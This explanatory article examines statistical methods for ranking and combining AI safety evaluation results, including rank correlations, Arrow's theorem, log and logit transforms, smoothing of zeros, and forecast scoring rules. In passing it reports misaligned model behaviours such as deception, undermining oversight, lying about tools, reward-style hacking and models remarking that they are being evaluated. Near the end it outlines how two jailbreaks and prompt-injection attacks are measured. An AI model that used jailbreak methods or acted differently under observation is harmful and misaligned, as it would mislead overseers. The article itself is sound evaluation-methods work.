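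Published formulas can mishandle ties. Afolabi and Lee also report a pairwise reversal rate. Its denominator includes only the pairs that both rankings separate, but its numerator, as printed, also includes pairs that are tied in one ranking and separated in the other. On the InjecAgent example, the formula would give 45/21, or 214%. The mismatch should make little difference to their own data, where average scores rarely tie exactly.

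Breaking ties arbitrarily is worse. If ten models scored zero on both tests and a spreadsheet listed them alphabetically each time, the comparison would gain 45 agreeing pairs that neither test supports.

A tie at zero may also mean only that the test was too narrow. Researchers often measure emergent misalignment with the same eight open-ended questions. On those questions, models trained on insecure code and models trained on wrong mathematics both had an average misalignment rate of 0.00. On Domingues and colleagues' set of 3,202 items, the insecure-code models showed a rise in discrimination (a score of 0.18) and the wrong-mathematics models showed a rise in deception (0.31).

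### Does public chat data put models in the right order?

Ranking the models separately within each category avoids the main weakness of the correlations in OpenAI's forecasting study. Knowing that fabricated facts are common in every model doesn't help predict which model fabricates most.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used this design to find out what people without access to OpenAI's private logs could learn from WildChat, a set of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the replies in 19 categories, and the researchers compared the failure rates with estimates from at least about 200,000 production conversations per model.

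In 18 of the categories, they ranked the five models by WildChat rate and again by production rate. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57. Unrelated rankings would average zero, and in a permutation test, shuffled data gave an equally high average with a probability of 2 in 100,000. The public conversations clearly carry some information about which model is worse at what. But 0.57 is far from a reliable ordering, since reversing three neighbouring models in a ranking of five and leaving the other two in place gives 0.60.

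Williams and colleagues also compared models in pairs. Using WildChat with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Without ties, that corresponds to a tau of about 0.28. The five-model panel also includes o3 and the original GPT-5, which may differ more from the other three and so be easier to rank.

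The average of 0.57 doesn't measure how far off the estimated rates were. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. In the six categories closely connected with agents and tool use, such as lying about tools, the multiplicative errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A ranking of the models in such a category could be correct even if the estimated failure rates were far off.

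### The match with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four developers. They sent the models 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies containing anything it judged misaligned. A model's score depended on how often its replies were flagged.

Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an automated audit developed at Anthropic. Petri has an AI system invent long conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight. The two orderings had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs, which gives a tau of 51/55, or 0.93. So one model's rank differed by two places between the orderings, two models' ranks differed by one place, and the other eight models held the same place in both.

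The agreement is surprising because WildChat contains little that resembles a Petri scenario. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Ordinary conversations may reveal a broad safety quality that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or, in the explanation they call more cautious, Petri's overall score may itself depend largely on common failures, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse. The two methods would then agree because both mostly measure ordinary quality, and we could learn little from their agreement about the rare behaviour Petri was built to find.

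To see how the second explanation could work, suppose three models make mild mistakes in 10%, 6% and 3% of conversations and severe ones in 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.2%. Ranking them by the share of conversations with any mistake gives the same order as ranking them by mild mistakes alone, and the reverse of the order for severe ones. A second method that also combined mild and severe mistakes would probably give the same ranking, and both would rank the model that makes severe mistakes most often as the safest.

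Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is correct. On either one, the WildChat score mainly reflects common failures, since a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 replies would add about one case to a model's total. It is unclear whether the models that avoid common failures also avoid severe ones. Ranking the same eleven models on Petri's high-stakes behaviours alone would help to answer this.

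There are other reasons for caution about the 0.973. Both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time, so ordering the models by release date might match Petri's ranking fairly well without any testing. Sheahan and Carroll don't report that baseline, which would be comparable to the no-change forecast for GPT-5.4. They also had to use release dates to infer the names of unlabelled models in the Petri chart. They warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the preference.

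### Small panels allow only a few values

With few models, a rank correlation can take only a limited set of values, so a correlation such as 0.976 is less precise than it looks. The table shows the correlation between two rankings that are identical except that two neighbouring models have swapped places.

| Models | Possible orders | Spearman after one swap | Tau after one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
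| 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 0.976 | 0.929 |
| 11 | about 40 million | 0.991 | 0.964 |
| 15 | about 1.3 trillion | 0.996 | 0.981 |

With three models, two unrelated tests produce the same ranking one time in six. With eight, identical rankings are very unlikely to occur by chance, but the Spearman correlation still cannot fall between 0.976 and 1 unless some models tie.

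Domingues and colleagues checked how much their ranking of eight models depended on their scoring rules. They counted a reply as misaligned if its score fell below one cut-off, and ignored replies whose coherence fell below another. They ranked the models under 15 combinations of the two cut-offs. The lowest correlation with the original ranking was 0.976, which they point out is what a single swap of neighbours produces. All the swaps were among the four models in the middle of the table, so the ranking was about as stable as it could be, given how close their scores were.

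A rank correlation would stay at 1 even if every score doubled, so they also checked the scores themselves. For seven of the models, the standard deviation across the 15 combinations was between 3% and 12% of the model's average. For Qwen3.8-27B the percentage means little, because its average is so close to zero. Other papers could easily report both the rank correlation and how far the scores moved.

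A swap counts the same whether the two models' scores are close or far apart. If Llama and Ministral had changed places instead of the two smaller Gemma models, the correlation would also have been 0.976, but the change would have been much harder to dismiss as noise.

### Averaging ranks depends on who else is in the table

Evaluators often need one overall order of models from a benchmark with several tests. A common method is to rank the models on each test and average each model's ranks. This avoids adding rates that have no common unit, and no single extreme rate can decide the result. But how two models compare then depends on which other models the evaluator included.

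Suppose model A has a lower failure rate than model B on two of three tests. If the table has only these two models, A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, for a mean of 1.33, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, for a mean of 1.67, so A ranks first. The evaluator then adds models C and D.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean rate | Mean rank (A and B only) | Mean rank (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.13% | 1.33 | 2.00 |
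| B | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.67% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.83% | | 2.67 |
| D | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.00% | | 3.67 |

B now leads with an average rank of 1.67 to A's 2.00, although neither model has changed. C and D score below both models on the first two tests, so they don't affect A's or B's ranks there. On the third test they land between B and A, which pushes A from second place to fourth. A still trails B by 0.4 percentage points on that test, but the gap in rank is now three places instead of one.

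The mean win rate has the same problem. It is the share of the other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. With *m* models and no ties, it equals (*m* − mean rank)/(*m* − 1), so it produces the same order as the mean rank. A's win rate is 67% with or without C and D, while B's rises from 33% to 78% when they are added.

C and D are slightly worse than B on every test, as weaker versions of the same model might be. Benavoli and colleagues warn that researchers who enter a new algorithm together with several weaker variants increase its apparent lead over a rival. When the rival wins a test, it ranks one place ahead of the new algorithm, but when the new algorithm wins, all its variants may rank between the two. A developer could improve a model's position on a safety leaderboard the same way without making the model safer.

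Benavoli and colleagues mainly criticize a significance test based on mean ranks. In one example, they compared seven real classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, on 54 datasets. They tested one pair alongside each of the ten possible choices of two of the other classifiers. The difference between the pair was statistically significant in seven cases and not in the other three. They recommend tests that use only the results of the two algorithms being compared, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gave this pair a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers were included.

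The effect also appears in published benchmark data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied language models' results on exam questions in 57 subjects, with each model scored on accuracy, speed and length of answer. For world history, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by mean rank, and Claude 3 Opus came third. They then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude. Claude fell to fifth, behind two models it had beaten. Adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

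### Arrow's theorem

One fix is to compare models two at a time and rank A above B if A wins on more tests, so that no third model can affect the comparison. But the results can form a cycle, in which every model loses to another and none is best. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. On formal logic questions, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length.

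The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this kind of difficulty has no general solution. His theorem concerns voters who rank candidates, but the tests in a benchmark can take the place of the voters and the models that of the candidates. With at least two tests and three models, no method of combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
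- It produces a consistent overall order, without cycles.
- If every test puts A ahead of B, so does the overall order.
- No single test always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each test orders A and B.

Mean rank violates the last condition and majority comparison violates the second. Using one test and ignoring the rest satisfies everything except the fourth.

The theorem covers methods that use only the rankings. A mean of the failure rates also uses their sizes, and in the example A's mean is 1.13% and B's is 1.67% whether or not C and D are present. This is a reason to keep the rates when they share a unit. Averaging doesn't help when one test reports a percentage and another a harm grade.

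Zhang and Hardt (2024), whose work Gordienko and colleagues build on, used Arrow's theorem to show a trade-off between diversity and stability in benchmarks with many tasks. The more the tasks differ, the more easily the ranking changes. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) replaces the usual mean score with a set of voting rules that users choose from according to their preferences. This makes the choice of rule explicit, but Arrow's theorem still applies to any rule that uses only the order of the models.

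Gordienko and colleagues question the first condition, since real tests don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Majority comparison gives a consistent order if, for example, the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be placed along one line so that each test has a best point on it and ranks models lower the further they are from that point in either direction. A line from the most permissive model to the most cautious might work for some safety tests. A test of harmful assistance would rank the cautious end highest, a test of needless refusals would rank the permissive end highest, and a test of borderline requests might rank the middle highest. In the exam data, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that the researchers tried. Evaluators therefore can't assume that rankings are single-peaked,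 but they can check before choosing a rule.

*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), a paper on algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem, treats Arrow's theorem as a reason not to force every candidate into one order. In the four-model example, an evaluator could use this approach by ranking one model above another only if it did better on all three tests. B would then rank above C, and C above D. A would be unranked relative to the other three, because it beats them on the first two tests and loses to them on the last.

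## How should failure rates be transformed, and what happens to zeros?

Comparing failure rates directly, rather than by rank, requires deciding which differences count as equal. On the ordinary scale, going from 0.1% to 1.1% is as large a change as going from 50% to 51%, since both add ten failures per 1,000 trials. A log scale compares ratios, so the first change, an elevenfold increase, is much larger than the second, a 2% increase. The choice of scale determines how much each category contributes to an average. The log scale also can't be applied directly when a model never fails a test, because zero has no logarithm.

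### Logarithms and log odds

Every doubling of a rate adds the same amount to its natural logarithm, 0.69. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, which are the failures divided by the non-failures:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the odds of failure are 1 to 999, or about 0.001001, which is almost the same as the rate. The log of the rate and the logit, which is the log of the odds, are therefore nearly equal when failures are rare, and the difference between them grows as the rate rises.

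| Change in failure rate | Step in logarithm | Step in logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 40% to 80% | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.01 | 0.70 |

A rise in the failure rate from 98% to 99% is small in ratio terms, but it halves the share of safe responses from 2% to 1%. On the logit scale, this rise is about as large as one from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Some rates are close to 100%. Williams and colleagues asked a copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or from a test. It identified 98.89% of the transcripts from one set of research questions as tests, and 99.99% of those from a group of tests for scheming. The logarithms of these rates are almost equal, but the odds are 89 to 1 and 9,999 to 1. This hundredfold gap in odds is very uncertain because there were so few exceptions, four in 360 transcripts for the lower rate and about one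 in 10,000 for the higher.

The logit also gives the same comparison whether the evaluator reports failures or passes. In the invented example from the first section, model A fails 2% of the time in all five categories, while B fails 0.1% of the time in four and 9.6% in the fifth. The geometric mean of the failure rates makes B look eight times safer, but the geometric mean of the pass rates is 98.0% for A and 97.9% for B, which makes A look slightly safer. Averaging the logits and converting back gives failure rates of 2% for A and 0.25% for B, or pass rates of 98% and 99.75%, so B looks safer either way.

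*The arcsine is asinine* (Warton and Hui, 2011), a paper for ecologists, gives a further reason to use the logit when fitting a line to proportions. A line fitted to logits can't predict anything below 0% or above 100%. In one of the paper's examples, a line fitted to the untransformed percentages predicted that some leaves would lose −1.3% of their area.

For failure rates of a few per 100,000, the logarithm is simpler than the logit and gives the same answer. The logit is better for attack success rates, which can range from near zero to near 100% in the same table.

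### The geometric mean doesn't count failures

The geometric mean comes from averaging logarithms. For *n* rates,

(1/n)(ln x₁ + … + ln xₙ) = (1/n) ln(x₁ × … × xₙ) = ln[(x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)]

Exponentiating the mean of the logged rates gives their geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* rates. For rates of 1, 10 and 100 per 100,000, the geometric mean is 10 per 100,000 and the arithmetic mean is 37 per 100,000. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only if all the rates are equal.

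The geometric mean suits ratios because dividing one geometric mean by another gives the geometric mean of the individual ratios. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts, the typical ratio of forecast to outcome is therefore 18.2/26.9, or 0.68.

Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean can't be multiplied by the number of rates to recover their total. GPT-5.4's 20 rates add up to 1,444 flags per 100,000 replies (a reply can receive more than one flag), so their arithmetic mean is 72.2. Their geometric mean is 26.9, and multiplying it by 20 gives 538, little more than a third of the total.

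Changes in the geometric mean are also a poor guide to changes in the number of failures. Suppose a new version of model B halves its failure rate in the first four categories, but its failure rate in the fifth rises by half, to 14.4%. The geometric mean falls by 38%, but with 1,000 trials per category, the total number of failures rises from 100 to 146.

Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, point out that for economic data, an average effect on logarithms can be converted into an effect on the mean only under special conditions, such as everyone's outcome changing by the same percentage. Economists often want logarithms anyway, they explain, because a policymaker who cares about inequality would want to distinguish between giving every American $100 and giving Elon Musk $35 billion, which raise average income by about the same amount.

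This justification doesn't easily apply to failures. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich, but the 300th user to receive a fabricated fact is harmed as much as the first. A geometric mean of failure rates needs a different justification, such as the lack of a common unit between categories.

### Trimmed means and medians

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values from each end and averages the rest. The median is the limiting case, in which everything except the middle goes. For GPT-5.4's 20 rates, the results per 100,000 replies are:

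| Summary | Categories averaged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 20 | 72.2 |
| Mean after trimming 10% from each end | 16 | 53.6 |
| Mean after trimming 20% from each end | 12 | 32.8 |
| Median | 2 | 24.9 |

Trimming 20% from each end removes the four kinds of dishonesty that make up most of the total. It also removes extremism and self-harm, which are among the four rarest categories. As far as anyone knows, none of these values is a measurement error.

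A trimmed mean, like the median, is better suited to repeated measurements of one quantity than to a set of different failures. For model B, trimming one category from each end would remove the 9.6% and leave a mean of 0.1%.

Trimmed means and medians can handle zeros because a zero is the lowest value, and its exact size has little or no effect on the result.

### No failures in how many trials?

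One zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other rates are, and makes a log-scale correlation impossible to compute. The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small amount to the observed counts. Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing. For *K* failures in *N* trials, the smoothed rate is

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

This amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to the data. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It gives the mean estimate of the rate after updating a standard prior (a distribution over possible rates before seeing any data) with the observed results. An older alternative, Laplace smoothing, adds one failure and one success.

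Smoothing hardly affects a category with many failures, raising the rate by about 3% when there are 15. If a category has no failures, its smoothed rate depends entirely on the number of trials.

| Trials, all without a failure | Jeffreys | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.98% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 100,000 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

A model with no failures in 1,000 trials gets a rate a hundred times as high as one with no failures in 100,000. This difference reasonably reflects the evidence, because 100,000 clean trials rule out much lower failure rates, but it is misleading as a comparison of the models' behaviour, since neither has failed.

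The OpenAI study has zeros of this kind. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 0.018% of about 299,000 production conversations and in none of the 360 transcripts from the set of research questions. They report that zero without smoothing. Jeffreys smoothing would change it to 0.14%, nearly eight times the production rate. But at the production rate, 360 transcripts would contain only 0.06 cases on average, so we would expect to see none if the two rates were equal.

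A smoothed zero can strongly affect a geometric mean. Suppose two models each fail 1% of the time in four categories and never in a fifth. The evaluator ran 1,000 trials of the fifth category on one model and 100,000 on the other. After smoothing, the geometric means are 0.55% and 0.22%, so the model with more trials looks two and a half times safer. A developer could therefore improve its score by running more trials of the tests its model always passes.

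A log-scale correlation can change even more. The earlier example had five models that fail between one and five times in 1,000 on each of two tests. Suppose we add a sixth model that never fails either test. The table uses Jeffreys smoothing for the log-scale correlation and the observed rates for the others.

| | Five models | Sixth model: 0 in 1,000 | Sixth model: 0 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
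| Log-scale | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Pearson | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Spearman | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

With 100,000 trials and no failures, the sixth model is so far from the others on the log scale that the two tests appear to agree almost perfectly. Pearson and Spearman don't depend on the number of trials here, because the model's observed failure rate is zero in both cases.

The choice of smoothing constant also matters when there are many zeros. In the InjecAgent results of Li and colleagues, ten of the twelve models never failed, and the geometric mean of the rates is 1.5% with Jeffreys smoothing and 2.6% with Laplace smoothing. Because ten of the rates in that average come from the smoothing formula, it would be more informative to report that ten models had no failures in 50 trials and to list the other two.

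Running the same number of trials on every model in every category removes the artefact caused by unequal samples, but not the dependence on the constant.

### A forecast built on zeros

Zeros also affected one of the baselines in the OpenAI study. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, called Challenging Prompts, which give a failure rate on difficult prompts, not in ordinary use. To convert one into the other, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

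ln(production rate) = α × ln(failure rate on the prompts) + β

They estimated α and β from three earlier models and then inserted GPT-5.4's result on the prompts.

For extremism, none of the three earlier models had failed on any prompt. Smoothing kept the logarithms finite, but smoothed zeros can differ only if the number of prompts differs, so any slope in the fitted line must come from sample sizes. GPT-5.4 didn't fail on these prompts either, and the line estimated a rate of 0.1 per 100,000, when the real rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

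For non-violent wrongdoing, the earlier models failed on 7.7% to 16.3% of prompts, and GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0%. The estimated rate was 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

Deployment simulation beat these estimates overall. On the score Williams and colleagues used, 59% of its net advantage came from two categories, extremism and non-violent wrongdoing. The simulation would still have been ahead without them, but by less than half as much. The comparison partly measured how badly a log-scale forecast does when its input is a smoothed zero.

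### The case against adding a constant

Transformations such as ln(1 + Y) are defined at zero and behave like a logarithm for large values. Chen and Roth prove that, with any such transformation, if a treatment changes how many people have a zero outcome, changing the units of Y can make the treatment's average effect on the transformed outcome as large or as small as desired. For example, measuring income in cents instead of dollars makes the added 1 a hundred times smaller relative to income, so moving someone from zero to a positive income counts for more.

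When the units change by a large factor *a*, the estimated effect changes by approximately

ln(a) × (change in the share of non-zero outcomes)

To test how much this matters, Chen and Roth repeated the analyses of ten papers from the *American Economic Review* after multiplying the outcome by 100. In five of them, the estimated effect changed by more than its original size. One was a trial in South Africa that gave people certified test results to show to others. Its estimate rose from 0.201 to 0.453, a change of 0.252. The treatment had raised the share of non-zero outcomes by 0.055, so the formula predicts a change of 4.61 × 0.055, or 0.253.

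With failure rates, too, the result depends on the constant added before taking logarithms. Suppose a model fails 10 times per 100,000 in each of 20 categories, and further training eliminates the failures in four of them and changes nothing else. The total number of failures falls by 20%. The geometric mean of the adjusted rates falls by 38% if the analyst adds 1 per 100,000 to every rate, and by 75% if the analyst adds 0.01. In Jeffreys smoothing, the constant is effectively half a failure divided by the number of trials, so a larger sample shrinks it relative to the rates, as a change of units can.

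This objection is strongest when the zeros are real, such as the earnings of people who have no job. A safety evaluator who sees no failures usually assumes that the true rate is low but positive. Chen and Roth suggest modelling the measurement error when a zero is a noisy measurement of something positive, and Jeffreys smoothing is a simple model of that kind. It gives a sensible estimate for a single cell, but not enough information to support a percentage change between two cells with no observed failures.

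Logits have an equivalent problem because they are infinite at both 0% and 100%. For percentages that don't come from counts, Warton and Hui suggest adding the smallest non-zero value in the data to the numerator and denominator of the odds, which they call an ad hoc solution. In their leaf data, that value was 0.48%. The general conclusion didn't seem to depend on this choice, but the slope of the fitted line did, so they encourage readers to try several values.

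For counts, Warton and Hui recommend leaving the observed rates untransformed and using logistic regression. It assumes that the logit of the true rate follows a line and treats the observed failures as random draws from that rate, so nothing has to be added to a count of zero. In their simulations, logistic regression usually detected real differences more often than analysing transformed proportions. But the method works by sharing information between cells. If the analyst gives every cell a separate rate, a zero still pushes the estimated logit towards minus infinity.

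The arcsine transformation, which takes the arcsine of the square root of the rate, is another option and is defined at zero. For small rates it is almost the same as the square root, so the steps from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 9 failures per 100,000 are almost equal. Averaging model B's five rates this way gives 0.78%, between the geometric mean of 0.25% and the arithmetic mean of 2%. *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* objects that the transformed values have no intuitive meaning, whereas a logit is at least the logarithm of the odds.

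One technical advantage of the arcsine is that, with equal numbers of trials, sampling noise is about the same size at every rate except very close to 0% and 100%. *Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?* criticizes the logit for lacking this property and concludes that researchers should avoid logistic regression. The criticism is correct when researchers compute logits from observed rates and treat them as equally precise, but it is much weaker against logistic regression on counts, which already allows noise to vary with the rate.

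Chen and Roth offer several alternatives, and the choice depends on why the researcher wanted a logarithm:

- To get a percentage, report the change in the mean as a percentage of the old mean. This requires only that the mean isn't zero.
- To give rare failures more weight, state the value of reaching zero openly, for example by counting the step from 1 in 100,000 to none as a tenfold reduction.
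- To understand both kinds of change, report how many categories went to zero separately from the proportional change in the others.

For a safety table, the last option is usually the clearest, with the number of trials beside each zero.

### Three ways to score a forecast

The choice between absolute and relative differences returns when someone scores a forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts a failure rate *p*, and the evaluator then observes *K* failures in *N* trials, a rate of *r* = *K*/*N*. The OpenAI study discusses three scores:

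- Absolute error is |p − r|.
- Symmetric multiplicative error is the larger of p/r and r/p.
- Binomial negative log-likelihood, per trial, is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

The negative log-likelihood measures how surprising the observed count is if the forecast is right. For 20 failures in 1,000 trials, it is 0.0980 per trial for a forecast of 2%, 0.1020 for 1% and 0.1044 for 4%. Lower is better, and forecasting the observed rate gives the lowest value.

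Williams and colleagues report multiplicative error in most of their paper because they are concerned about large multiplicative errors. They smooth both the forecast and observed rates so that the ratio is always finite. For their preregistered tests they switched to the likelihood, explaining that multiplicative error is poorly suited to statistical testing. The likelihood fits data that are counts of failures in a sample. It can also be calculated from the raw count, even if that is zero, so only the forecast needs smoothing.

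Unlike multiplicative error, the likelihood is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by predicting the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 5 per 100,000 and the evaluator checks 20,000 replies, so that one failure is expected. After Jeffreys smoothing, a forecast of 5 per 100,000 has an average multiplicative error of 2.05, while a forecast of 6.7 has an average error of 1.97, so a forecaster who knew the true rate would score better by overstating it. The problem shrinks as the number of failures grows, but multiplicative error is most useful for rare categories, which have few failures.

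The likelihood has a weakness of its own, which appears when one subtracts the score of a perfect forecast. For rare failures, the remaining penalty is approximately

r × [p/r − 1 − ln(p/r)]

The part in brackets depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome. The penalty is that part multiplied by the real rate, so being wrong by a factor of 2.5 adds a penalty a hundred times as large in a category that is a hundred times as common.

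Three of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show the effect. Rates and absolute errors are per 100,000 replies, and the likelihood penalty is in units of 10⁻⁴.

| | Fabricated facts | Calculator hacking | Extremism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 127.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Real rate | 322.3 | 35.2 | 4.6 |
| Absolute error | 195.1 | 33.5 | 3.3 |
| Multiplicative error | 2.5 | 21 | 3.5 |
| Likelihood penalty | 10.5 | 7.3 | 0.25 |
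| Itakura–Saito loss | 0.60 | 16.7 | 1.3 |

The part in brackets is more than six times as large for calculator hacking as for fabricated facts, but fabricated facts are nine times as common. The 2.5-fold miss on fabricated facts therefore gets a larger penalty than the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking.

The last row shows a score that is proper and also depends only on the ratio. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used it to judge estimates of how likely a model is to produce a given rare word. For a true probability *r* and an estimate *p*, the Itakura–Saito loss is

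r/p − ln(r/p) − 1

This error measure was chosen so that the most probable words wouldn't dominate the results. It also penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety forecasts. An estimate 21 times too low gets a penalty of 16.7, compared with about 2.1 for one 21 times too high.

However, an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoid this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) objects that in realistic use nobody knows those probabilities, since they are what the method is supposed to estimate. It proposes another proper score, with a correction to keep common events from dominating the total.

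### One category decides the main test

The main preregistered hypothesis was that deployment simulation would beat the "nothing will change" forecast. For each category, Williams and colleagues subtracted the no-change forecast's likelihood score from the simulation's. A negative difference favours the simulation. These are the largest differences, in units of 10⁻⁴:

| Category | Difference |
|---|---|
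| Fabricated facts | +9.96 |
| Calculator hacking | +5.70 |
| Conceals uncertainty | +1.38 |
| Confirmation hacking | −1.03 |
| Lying about tools | −9.74 |
| The other 15 categories together | +0.19 |
| Sum of all 20 | +6.46 |

The positive sum means the simulation did worse. Leaving out fabricated facts would change the sum to −3.50, which would mean the simulation did better. Leaving out lying about tools instead would make it +16.20.

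Fabricated facts and lying about tools account for 63% of the total if we ignore the signs. The nine kinds of disallowed content, together with mental health and emotional reliance, account for 7%. Sexual content involving minors, one of the most serious categories in the table, contributes 0.1%, so a forecaster could do very badly there without affecting the test.

A sign-flip test checked whether the result could be due to chance. If the two forecasts were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore averages the differences under all 1,048,576 combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average favours the simulation at least as strongly as the observed average does. It was 0.66, so the test does not support the hypothesis.

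Correcting one mistyped value changed the sign of the result. With the wrong GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, mentioned in the first section, the average difference was −0.78 × 10⁻⁴ in the simulation's favour (p = 0.20). After the correction, it was +0.32 × 10⁻⁴. Neither difference is statistically significant.

The rates that Williams and colleagues list also allow a comparison of the two forecasts by other scores.

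| Score across the 20 categories | Deployment simulation | "Nothing will change" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, per 100,000 | 23.7 | 18.9 |
| Mean multiplicative error | 2.60 | 2.05 |
| Geometric mean of multiplicative errors | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| Median multiplicative error | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Categories with the smaller error | 11 | 9 |

The no-change forecast does better on the two arithmetic means, and the simulation does slightly better on the other three measures. Multiplicative errors are skewed, so their arithmetic mean has the same weakness as an arithmetic mean of failure rates. Calculator hacking alone accounts for 40% of the simulation's total. Without it, the means would be 1.65 for the simulation and 1.99 for the no-change forecast.

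Switching from the likelihood to multiplicative error therefore changes which category determines the winning forecast, and an analyst who could choose the score afterwards could have declared either forecast the winner. Williams and colleagues avoided this by registering the likelihood test before they saw the outcomes.

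## When can results from several safety tests be combined into one score?

Williams and colleagues could compare their forecasts with the outcomes because both were shares of ordinary replies labelled by the same AI graders. Results from different safety tests are seldom this comparable. One test may count an attack as successful only if it works on the first try, while another allows hundreds of tries. A composite score, which combines a model's results on several tests into one number, may still average the two results.

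### Comparing two attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate, measured on one set of prompts, replies and judgements, as an estimate of the probability that a given kind of attack would succeed against a system. To define that probability, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests the attackers make, and what the attackers know and can do. Papers often leave some of this out, so two rates with the same name can estimate different probabilities.

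A comparison is sound if it meets two conditions:

- Conceptual coherence: comparing the two probabilities would support the conclusion if we knew both exactly.
- Measurement validity: each rate is an accurate measurement of its probability.

A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail on coherence, and recruiting more patients wouldn't fix this.

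Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, the reported success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The researchers generated only one reply per request for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, but for Generation Exploitation they generated eight at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one. If a single reply succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but these two rates can't show it. Chouldechova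 and colleagues suggest giving Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 tries as well, using the strings it produces during its search.

The same mismatch can occur within one set of published results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, the tracker counts success within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 2.3% on the prompt-injection test. A reader can compare that with another model's prompt-injection rate, but not with a one-attempt rate for chemical misuse. Gray Swan avoids mixing these measures by reporting each benchmark separately.

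Measurement can also go wrong when the probabilities are comparable. Suppose attacks really succeed at a rate *α*. If the judge recognizes a share *t* of the successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failed attacks, the expected result is

observed rate = tα + f(1 − α)

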